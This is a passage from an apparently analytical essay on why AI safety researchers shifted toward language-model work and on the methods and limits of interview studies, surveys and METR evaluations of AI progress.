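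In a comment on Ngo's essay, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague described a case in which researchers resisted the incentives. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group didn't publish these ideas and kept developing a theory of agents made up of other agents, even though it foresaw where language models were going. Kulveit says it then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, though its finances have improved since 2026. If groups like this one shrink while others grow, the field as a whole will move toward better-funded work even if no individual researcher chooses problems for the money.

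Imitation can have a similar effect. Another commenter thought that many junior researchers took up AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to escape oversight, because Redwood Research was doing it, without fully understanding Redwood's reasons. The commenter partly blamed training programmes and small grants that required people to start building things by about the third day, when they might have done better to read for six weeks. In this account, an expectation at Redwood influenced what junior researchers worked on, even though they may never have held it themselves.

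### The same pressures among language researchers

If researchers who aren't trying to build or control AGI also moved towards large language models, the move doesn't require any expectation about AGI. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 researchers, about two-thirds of them academics, in natural language processing, the field that gets computers to work with human language. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, the period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

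Participants described a cycle that begins when an influential paper introduces a method and many researchers quickly apply it to every task they can think of. The ideas are obvious and likely to succeed, so the work has low status, but it gets noticed. One participant joked that you could find their papers of this kind by sorting their Google Scholar page from most cited to least. Once the easy results run out, researchers look for the method's flaws or for something new, and eventually another breakthrough starts the cycle again.

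Software also steers researchers toward the prevailing approach. One participant told Gururaja and colleagues that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". New students used to need six months to get started, but with the standard tools they now need a few weeks. Researchers whose ideas don't fit those tools have to build everything from scratch while competing with people who use them. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited a single language model, Google's BERT. A participant also warned that anyone who breaks with the prevailing approach will get bad reviews.

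Funders had shaped the field long before that. Older participants remembered "patient money" that came without demands for particular results from DARPA, the US military's research agency. After a new director arrived in 2001, the agency wanted measurements every year. Some participants thought this deprived risky ideas of funding, and connected it with the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others thought measurement had rid the field of elegant methods that didn't work.

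These researchers aren't a perfect comparison group. Gururaja and colleagues mention a 2022 survey in which many people in the field feared that AI could cause a catastrophe this century, so some may have had AGI in mind. Safety researchers also post much of their work on forums, where hostile reviewers have less power over them. Still, the participants attributed a very similar change of topic to tools, citations, reviewers and funders. A safety researcher who moved to language models in those years was under most of the same pressures, so they would have had reasons to move even without a forecast.

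### Grants and papers

Interviews depend on what people say about their motives, so it helps to look at what they did too. One analyst has compiled a database of 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. It covers 129 organisations and people and 18 research directions. Work on foundations and strategy makes up 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6% of those from 2024 to 2026, while technical safety research rises to about 60%. The change is real, but the 67% is based on only nine events, and the analyst searched much more thoroughly for recent events.

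The compiler's most striking finding is that grant money and scientific attention are distributed differently across research directions. Interpretability is the extreme case, with about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. The compiler calculated the expected number by multiplying interpretability's grant money by the field's average number of papers per dollar. As a hypothetical example, if the field produced 10 papers per $1 million in grants, a direction with $1 million would be expected to produce 10 papers, and one that produced 370 would have 37 times the expected number.

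The growth in interpretability papers, from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025 on only about $1 million in grants, is weaker evidence against the funding explanation than it seems, because the calculation leaves out most of the money. It excludes the salaries Anthropic pays its own interpretability researchers. It also excludes the $50 million that Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised from investors, which the database lists separately. Adding the Goodfire investment alone would bring interpretability roughly into line with the field's average. Grants for training programmes, which the database counts as field-building, must also have supported some people who went on to study interpretability.

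Whether grants or research came first varies between research directions. The database lists no grants specifically for evaluations of dangerous abilities before 2024, and about $97 million from then on, most of it from new government institutes. Organisations such as ARC Evals and Apollo Research had started this work in 2022 and 2023, so their founders didn't wait for a dedicated funding category. For AI control, the database includes grants from 2021 that went to Redwood as an organisation, and counts them as control funding because of what Redwood did later. This makes the funding seem to come before the research, which became a formal programme only by 2023.

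A lack of funding doesn't clearly explain why theorists stopped either, since agent foundations received more grant money per paper than the field's average. The paper count is unreliable, however, because a keyword search misses papers that don't use the name "agent foundations", which is newer than much of the work.

The number of papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as companies made it a standard way to train commercial chatbots. Many of the researchers who wrote them probably weren't thinking about AGI when they chose the topic. These counts also leave out research that companies keep private. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because his work now involves details of how Anthropic trains its models.

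Records of who works with whom might show whether like-minded people cluster together, as the selection explanation predicts. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers, then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

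They report that 83.1% of these collaborations were between people in the same camp. The same-camp share was 73.5% among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. These three percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one camp or the other. But 51% of the regular authors had a mixed record, using the vocabulary of both camps, so the calculation seems either to leave them out or to assign them to a side. The field is therefore less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests.

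The method also guarantees some clustering, because authors get their labels from their papers and collaborators share at least one paper. Two researchers who have written all their papers together, for example, will always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared the result with randomly shuffled labels, but this doesn't remove the problem.

Their other results are more modest. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps, compared with 86.4% with shuffled labels. Nearly all of this dependence on a few authors arises because a few people collaborate with a great many others.

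*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, most of them from the websites of research organisations and individual researchers. Judging by the titles and abstracts, safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities, while ethics researchers dealt with injustice and harm that people already experience. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

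The expectation explanation predicts this, since people who fear future systems seem to study them. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their safety papers partly from organisations such as MIRI and Redwood, which exist because their founders had that fear. An abstract also shows how a researcher presents a problem, which may differ from why she chose it. Somebody who enjoys working out how neural networks function could add a sentence about future catastrophes to an experiment she would have done anyway.

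### What experts would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) took another approach, asking experts separately how much a problem matters and how easily money could solve it. They invited 515 people to rate areas of technical safety and security research from a list of 105, and 53 researchers did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, on two five-point scales. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

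Each area's score, out of 25, was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating. Most of the leading areas involved testing models, monitoring them or predicting what they will be able to do. The top one, on forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, or 21.25 overall. Only three people had rated its importance, and it would have dropped to third place if one of them had given it a four instead of a five. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because even fewer people had rated them.

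The lowest-rated areas were in ordinary machine-learning theory, such as the question of why very large networks don't simply memorise their training data, so their scores are weak evidence about agent foundations. The ratings for iterated distillation and amplification, a version of the idea Christiano began with, are a better guide to the move away from theory. Nine people rated it, giving it 4.00 for importance and 3.22 for tractability. Eight people gave 4.25 and 3.25 to the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. These experts doubted that two years and $10 million would achieve much, rather than thinking the problems unimportant for the AI they expected.

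That supports the idea that testability influences researchers' choice of problems more than expectations do, though the survey's definition of tractability favours quick, measurable work. The definition resembles the annual measurements that some of Gururaja's participants blamed for the long neglect of neural networks. The respondents were also mostly judging their own specialities. An expert who has spent five years on evaluations may have chosen them because they seemed promising, or may have come to see them that way through the work. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report what respondents expected from AGI, so nobody can check whether people who expected it sooner preferred different areas.

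### Which explanation fits best

Most researchers who took up language models after 2020 probably did so for reasons that need no explanation beyond being able to test their ideas and find jobs. Language researchers with other aims made a similar move. The survey's experts faulted theoretical work more for being intractable than for being unimportant, and safety researchers have said they were waiting for something to experiment on.

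Expectations seem to have mattered most early on, and among a few unusually influential people. Christiano proposed aligning prosaic AGI before there were capable language models to test. Amodei pushed to build larger models when many researchers doubted that scaling would produce much progress, and DeepMind's leaders focused on virtual worlds because of a belief about the body's role in intelligence. These decisions determined which models later researchers had available to study and which jobs they could apply for. A doctoral student who joined the field in 2024 may therefore be working on a problem that someone else chose in 2018 based on a forecast.

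Selection is the hardest explanation to assess because the records count papers and events, and those counts can change even if no individual researcher does. In a study of LessWrong, Harket had the same difficulty explaining why topics shifted after ChatGPT. Evidence from inside the labs is also hard to interpret because people there have short forecasts, high salaries and access to the best models, and many were already believers when they arrived.

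Major releases make it harder to tell whether expectations led a researcher to change topic. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT gave researchers a new system to study, led many people to expect AGI sooner, and drew billions of dollars into AI. If a researcher changed topic the following spring, any of these could have been the reason.

A study that followed the same people over time could separate some of these explanations. It might recruit 300 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits and ask them every three months when they expected AGI and what they thought it would be built from. They would also list their current projects, their funding, the models they could use and any alternatives they had considered. The study would have to keep following people who left the field, or it would mistake their departure for a change of opinion among those who stayed.

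Suppose an important new model comes out in the second year of the study and all the participants can use it. Sixty researchers who are about to choose a new project now expect AGI at least five years sooner than before, while 60 colleagues with similar jobs and funding haven't changed their forecasts. If 30 people in the first group and 12 in the second switch to a different kind of problem, expectations probably matter. If about 30 switch in each group, the new model is the better explanation. The order in which people changed jobs and forecasts would also test Ngo's suspicion. If they usually changed their forecasts a few months after changing jobs, the new forecasts can't have caused the moves.

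Researchers could study how funding affects the choice of problems without waiting for new data. The FTX Future Fund gave about $18.7 million to named AI safety projects in 2022 before it collapsed in November, the month ChatGPT came out. Some of its grantees suddenly lost their support while similar researchers with other donors did not, and both groups saw ChatGPT at the same time. If those who lost grants were much more likely to change topics over the next two years, money would be the likely reason. The comparison would be rough, because there were few grantees and other donors took over funding for some projects.

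A different weakness of the longer study is that participants who state a forecast four times a year may start to take it more seriously when they choose their work. The investigators could check for this by asking a randomly chosen third of participants for a forecast only at the beginning and the end.

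## Who agrees to talk, who asks and who codes the answers

Even the results of a study that followed 300 researchers for years would depend on which researchers agreed to join. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to talk about research automation, and 25 of them (14%) accepted. That is a fairly good rate for this group. Gates's interviews usually had a rate under 5%, and Field's earlier survey had a rate of about 10%.

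Twenty of the 25 called research automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but nobody knows what the other 157 think. The share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the others agree, to 97%, if they all do. Neither extreme is likely, but the interviews alone can't narrow the range. People who find the subject silly have a reason to ignore the invitation, and their absence makes the group look more worried than it is. Lab employees who are afraid of saying too much also have a reason to ignore it, which may make the group look less worried.

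Even if Field had drawn 25 names at random from all such researchers and everyone had taken part, chance would still make the results imprecise. A result of 20 out of 25 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91% for the true share, and halving the width of that range would take about 100 interviews. Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. All seven frontier-lab researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, but even if those seven had been a random sample, the true share among lab researchers could still be as low as 65%.

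The sample wasn't random, though, and ten of the 25 came through contacts and recommendations. Field asked for people who might disagree, which helps, but a researcher asked to name an opponent will probably think of a respected one from the same circle, not a stranger who finds the debate tedious. People are also more willing to help someone they know. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI tools, only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, but the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts.

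Small samples are much better for finding out what reasons people have than for measuring how common each reason is. If one researcher in ten holds an objection, 25 random interviews have a 93% chance of including at least one person who holds it (1 − 0.9²⁵). If only three in 100 hold it, the chance is 53%. Field's list of arguments for and against secrecy therefore probably includes most of the common ones, though the counts beside them are weak evidence of how common each one is. A lopsided sample can still miss a whole group of related reasons, as McLean's did when nobody from MIRI took part.

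Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus among AI researchers, but readers can easily mistake the figure in their abstract, 20 out of 25, for a poll result.

### What participants and employers allow

Field began each interview by reading out a consent script. Participants could skip any question, and they had 48 hours to withdraw or change their answers. They spoke for themselves, not their employers, and could review their quotations before publication. The paper identifies them by number and general job description.

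These promises probably persuaded some people to talk who would otherwise have refused, but they have drawbacks. Someone who called her company's safety plan a joke in an interview can soften the remark later, and readers won't know it was changed. Field and colleagues don't report how many people changed anything. Field also promised to delete even the anonymised transcripts when the research was complete, so nobody can check the interpretation later. Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small field. The paper's appendix names one doctoral student's university, perhaps with permission, and that may be almost enough for colleagues to guess who the student is.

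In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean named participants and got comments on early drafts from many of them. The names help readers judge how much each person is likely to know, and commenting on drafts let participants correct misunderstandings before they spread. But anyone from Anthropic who answered McLean's question about the field's mistakes had to expect that colleagues would read the answer.

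Employers' confidentiality rules can hide the basis of a forecast even when the researcher answers every question honestly. Suppose a lab researcher expects AGI within three years, mainly because of what she has seen an unreleased model do. She can't mention the model, so she talks about published test results instead, and the interviewer may wrongly conclude that those results convinced her.

Some companies also want to approve the final text. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers don't know whether OpenAI changed anything.

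### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators have been gaining more access than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It reasoned that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their conclusions.

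A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

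Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR began in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

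A British House of Commons committee later asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic couldn't provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

METR could still publish an opinion that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

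OpenAI began its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

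Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the promise.

None of this gives social scientists access to AI companies. Evaluators study models and safeguards, whereas a sociologist might want to know whether a team dropped a project after its manager began to expect AGI sooner. She would have to keep the company's secrets from its rivals and her notes on individual employees from the company, and the evaluators' agreements mainly cover the first duty. Companies also have less to gain from her research. Evaluators help them keep public pledges to work with outside assessors, while a study of how staff imagine the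 future mostly risks embarrassing them with quotations from employees.

The redaction rules may not stop an evaluator from publishing the date by which employees expect AGI. That date is neither customer data nor model architecture, so Anthropic's October terms might well allow it. METR already interviews staff, and a few more questions would take each of them perhaps ten minutes.

### Insiders and critical outsiders

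Powerful or highly expert people also assess whoever is interviewing them. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported in *Interviewing an Ultra-Elite* (1972) that the American Nobel laureates she interviewed soon noticed whether a question was standard or written for them, and resented the standard ones. Similarly, an AI researcher who has to explain what a language model is will probably give a polite, simplified interview. An interviewer from the field can skip the basics and ask about the weak point in an argument.

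But tailored questions make answers harder to count. McLean's questions changed gradually in response to participants' comments, so two people who appear on the same side of an issue may have answered slightly different questions.

Insiders also share assumptions with the people they interview, and both sides may fail to notice. Field's interview guide covers the risks of research automation, how worried participants are, how to reduce the risks and which limits nobody should cross. Its only question that touches on benefits is whether colleagues are worried or excited. Someone who mainly hopes that automated research will cure diseases might mention this only at the end, when Field asked whether there was anything to add. An interviewer who doubted the idea of AGI could have asked what money or reputation participants would lose if it never came.

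Friendships between interviewers and the researchers they study are a further complication. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. That is a sensible standard for an auditor, who must be willing to report wrongdoing. For an interviewer, the same ties are partly an advantage because people confide in friends, as Jasmine Sun found. But an insider may avoid asking questions that would damage a friendship, or may leave the answers out of the study.

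An interviewer who is a critical outsider faces different difficulties. A lab employee who looks her up and finds an article in which she calls AGI a marketing slogan may refuse to talk, or agree but choose every word carefully. The interviewer may also hear what she expects to hear. If a participant says, "I joined because I wanted to be where it was happening," the reason could be ambition or a sense of responsibility, and a critic might hear the first where an insider would hear the second.

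### From transcripts to counts

Field alone developed the codes used to interpret the 25 interviews, so the paper has no measure of agreement between coders. In Field's coding, 20 of the 25 participants (80%) ranked research automation among the worst risks. If a second coder had moved three of them into a milder category, the share would have fallen to 68%.

Field used Claude to classify participants' positions for the four charts. Each transcript went to a separate instance with a structured prompt. In the published example, on secrecy, Claude had to choose between "no clear position", "expects internal deployment", "uncertain/conditional" and "expects public deployment". It also had to quote supporting passages and state whether the participant had expressed the view openly or only implied it.

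A fresh instance of Claude doesn't get tired or remember the previous interview, and a person can check each decision against the quotations. But Field and colleagues don't report comparing Claude's choices with a human coder's.

The prompt also tells Claude what type of organisation the participant works for. This could exaggerate the divide between labs and universities, because a coder who knows that the speaker works at a frontier lab may read a vague remark as confidence. The type of organisation may have been clear from the transcripts anyway, but rerunning the prompts without that line would be an easy test. The "uncertain/conditional" category is also awkward because it combines people who have no idea what the labs will do with people who firmly expect each lab to do something different.

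Several human coders can at least measure how much they disagree. The three people who sorted 40 posts for the LessWrong study reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.615. This statistic compares the coders in pairs, so a post counts as three agreements if all three choose the same label and one if a single coder dissents. If the coders were unanimous on 28 posts and split on 12, they would agree in 96 of 120 comparisons, or 80%, which is about what the study found. Coders who used each label half the time would agree in 50% of comparisons by chance, so 80% agreement is 30 of the 50 percentage points available beyond chance, or a kappa of 0.60.

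The published kappa of 0.615 is slightly too high. With two labels, chance agreement can't be lower than 50%, so 80.1% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.60. Perhaps the coders occasionally used a third label, such as "unclear", or left a few posts unsorted. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty from using only 40 posts, which leaves a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

A kappa above 0.6 counts as substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb, but at least one of the three coders still disagreed about roughly three posts in ten. This disagreement helped persuade the team to place posts on a sliding scale as well as sort them. A single coder may notice the same difficulty but cannot show readers how large it is.

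### What people misjudge about themselves

Participants may also be wrong about themselves. A researcher who says she expects AGI by 2030 is the best available source on what she expects, but she is less reliable on why she expects it or how much AI already speeds up her work.

METR tested the last of these in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced open-source developers for 246 tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. Researchers who wrongly feel faster with AI will probably extrapolate from that feeling when interviewers ask how soon it will automate their jobs.

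METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

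If AI can finish a job in two hours and a person needs 20, a developer has a strong reason to keep that job out of the trial, so the results probably understate AI's benefit. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Measuring people's speed avoids relying on their own estimates, but the results still depend on who takes part and what they agree to have measured.

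In its survey from February to April 2026, METR tried to get better self-reports by asking about speed and value separately. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though her project may hardly need one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

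METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of added value. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR discarded only 3% of all responses for inconsistency, but consistent responses can still be wrong.

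Work records are another option. METR (2026) used transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code to estimate how much time seven of its staff saved in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13 on tasks where they used the tool. The analyst regarded these figures as a soft upper bound, since people choose to use AI where it helps most.

Companies have also based safety decisions on self-reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

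### Reducing the errors

Investigators can partly fix most of these problems with little effort. They can publish how many people they invited and how many accepted, for each recruitment route and type of employer. They can also ask everyone who declines an interview to answer one question, such as whether AI will automate most AI research within ten years. If 60 of Field's 157 had answered it, readers could have compared them with the 25 who gave interviews.

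Interview studies would also benefit from a right like Apollo's to describe the limits on their work. A paper could state who reviewed the text before publication and how many quotations participants changed or withdrew. Interviewers could also ask lab staff, "Does your answer depend on anything you can't discuss?" Staff could say yes without revealing a secret, and readers would know that the stated reasons are incomplete.

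An insider and a sceptical outsider could write the questions together and each interview a randomly assigned half of the participants. If participants admitted doubts to the insider but talked about money only with the outsider, the difference would show how much the answers depend on who is asking.

A second person could code five of 25 transcripts without knowing where the participants worked, which would take perhaps two days. The same five could be used to check a language model's coding. Self-reports improve when the questions are about recent events, such as which project a researcher last turned down, because investigators can compare the answers with papers and job changes. To learn how much AI speeds up research at a company, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity there. It also suggests actually taking AI away from some participants, in addition to its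 hypothetical question about how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a month.

Keeping interview transcripts in a restricted archive would let other researchers check the coding, but lab employees who know that strangers may read their words might leave out the doubts the interviewer hoped to hear. Investigators could let participants choose whether to have their transcript archived or deleted, then report whether the two groups answered differently.

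## How quickly the findings go out of date

Even an interview study with good recruitment and careful coding can mislead readers, because AI may have changed by the time they read it. When Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025, the best AI systems had a time horizon of one to two hours on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's January podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. The horizon had probably grown at least sixfold between the interviews and the paper's publication in March 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

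| Study | Fieldwork | Publication | Strongest models during the fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | February–March 2022 | First transcripts in 2022 | GPT-3 |
| Gururaja and colleagues | November 2022–May 2023 | 2023 | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | March 2023–February 2024 | May 2024 | GPT-4 |
| Forethought | March 2024 | 2025 | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus |
| Kaplan | From 2024 | Mostly unpublished | GPT-4 at first; Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by October 2026 |
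| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | March 2026 | GPT-5 |

McLean wrote up most interviews one to four months after they took place, and one early interview a year later. Delays like these matter more now than they did then. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it slightly more than doubles in four months and grows tenfold in a year.

### Five doublings

A lab researcher who wanted to put AI progress "on a calendar" told Field that a 40-hour time horizon was about five doublings away. Starting from 1.25 hours, it is exactly five (1.25 × 2⁵ = 40). At the researcher's assumed rate of one doubling every four months, AI would reach that horizon in spring 2027.

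In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At that doubling time, five doublings take 18 months, which moves the milestone to February or March 2027. The researcher had assumed a doubling time of four months, under which horizons would have grown from one to two hours to about 12 to 25 hours in the roughly fourteen and a half months since the interviews. Progress was therefore slightly faster than the researcher expected. Going from 27 hours to 40 takes a little over half a doubling, or about two more months.

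Some press reports suggest that AI has already passed the milestone. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as saying that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, so "a week" may be too generous.

METR had also changed the tasks. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had already warned in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. At that point it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The 2025 and 2026 figures are therefore not strictly comparable.

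ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The true value of METR's 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate, an error of that size would shift the date of the 40-hour milestone by just over four months in either direction.

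The researcher's choice of trend mattered more than any of this. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 210 days over the longer run. Five doublings take until July 2027 at the faster rate and July 2028 at the slower one. Both rates were reasonable choices at the time. The researcher picked an even faster one, which has turned out to be nearly right.

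But participants who brought up the 40-hour milestone were thinking of AI that carries out research projects by itself, and METR measured its 27 hours on tasks whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A success rate near half puts the time horizon for this work at around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

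Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a bigger gap at the stricter standard of an 80% success rate. He calculated that horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The success rates behind these comparisons may understate improvement, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may give harder ones to better agents. Still, the forecast in Field's study is on schedule only for tasks that METR can score easily.

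### Other expectations checked against events

Field's participants often expected that coming up with research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. So far, this has held. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

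Owen and Bye (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the models had never seen. The published method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars and achieved at most 15% of the published method's gain. METR similarly asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

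However, Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI predicted more accurately than human experts, in some situations, which ideas would work. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. Two of Field's participants considered recognising good ideas the hard part, but that obstacle could disappear quickly if AI becomes better at it than people.

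Executing research also turned out to be less uniform than participants suggested. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The expectation that AI would master execution first has so far come true for only some kinds of execution.

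The expectation that labs would keep their best research models to themselves is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as a research model. Field's definition covered any AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. The expectation has failed by that standard, since the models in METR's November update were public and METR tested them on skills that AI research requires. A weaker version of the expectation has held. Chan and colleagues write that companies use the relevant systems internally first, which gives them a head start even if they sell the same systems later. Nobody can say yet whether labs would release AI that can run a whole research programme.

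One nonprofit researcher told Field that internal-only models would be dangerous because outsiders would have less information. But outsiders can lack information even about models they can buy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

McLean's participants guessed what the first human-level AI would look like. No system meets McLean's definition yet, so the question is still open, but the evidence since then has favoured the seven participants who expected something like a scaled-up language model. Labs have improved both the training methods and the planning software, as these seven thought they would need to. According to Chan and colleagues, recent progress in maths and coding has relied on models that make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed.

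This also partly answers Gleave's worry that developers would run out of training data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support the current pace of progress after 2028. For now, though, models can learn from problems with checkable answers without much new human writing. Gleave had said that a data shortage would require a different kind of system, but so far training the same kind of system differently has been enough.

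Other remarks in *Big Picture AI Safety* still seem accurate because they were about how uneven AI's abilities would be. Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 40% chance that the first AI to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. Filan imagined Google hiring an unlimited number of graduates and argued that it would soon run out of people to supervise them. The agents at OpenAI in 2026 were in much the same position as those graduates, since they could do a few days' work but still needed people to decide which results to pursue.

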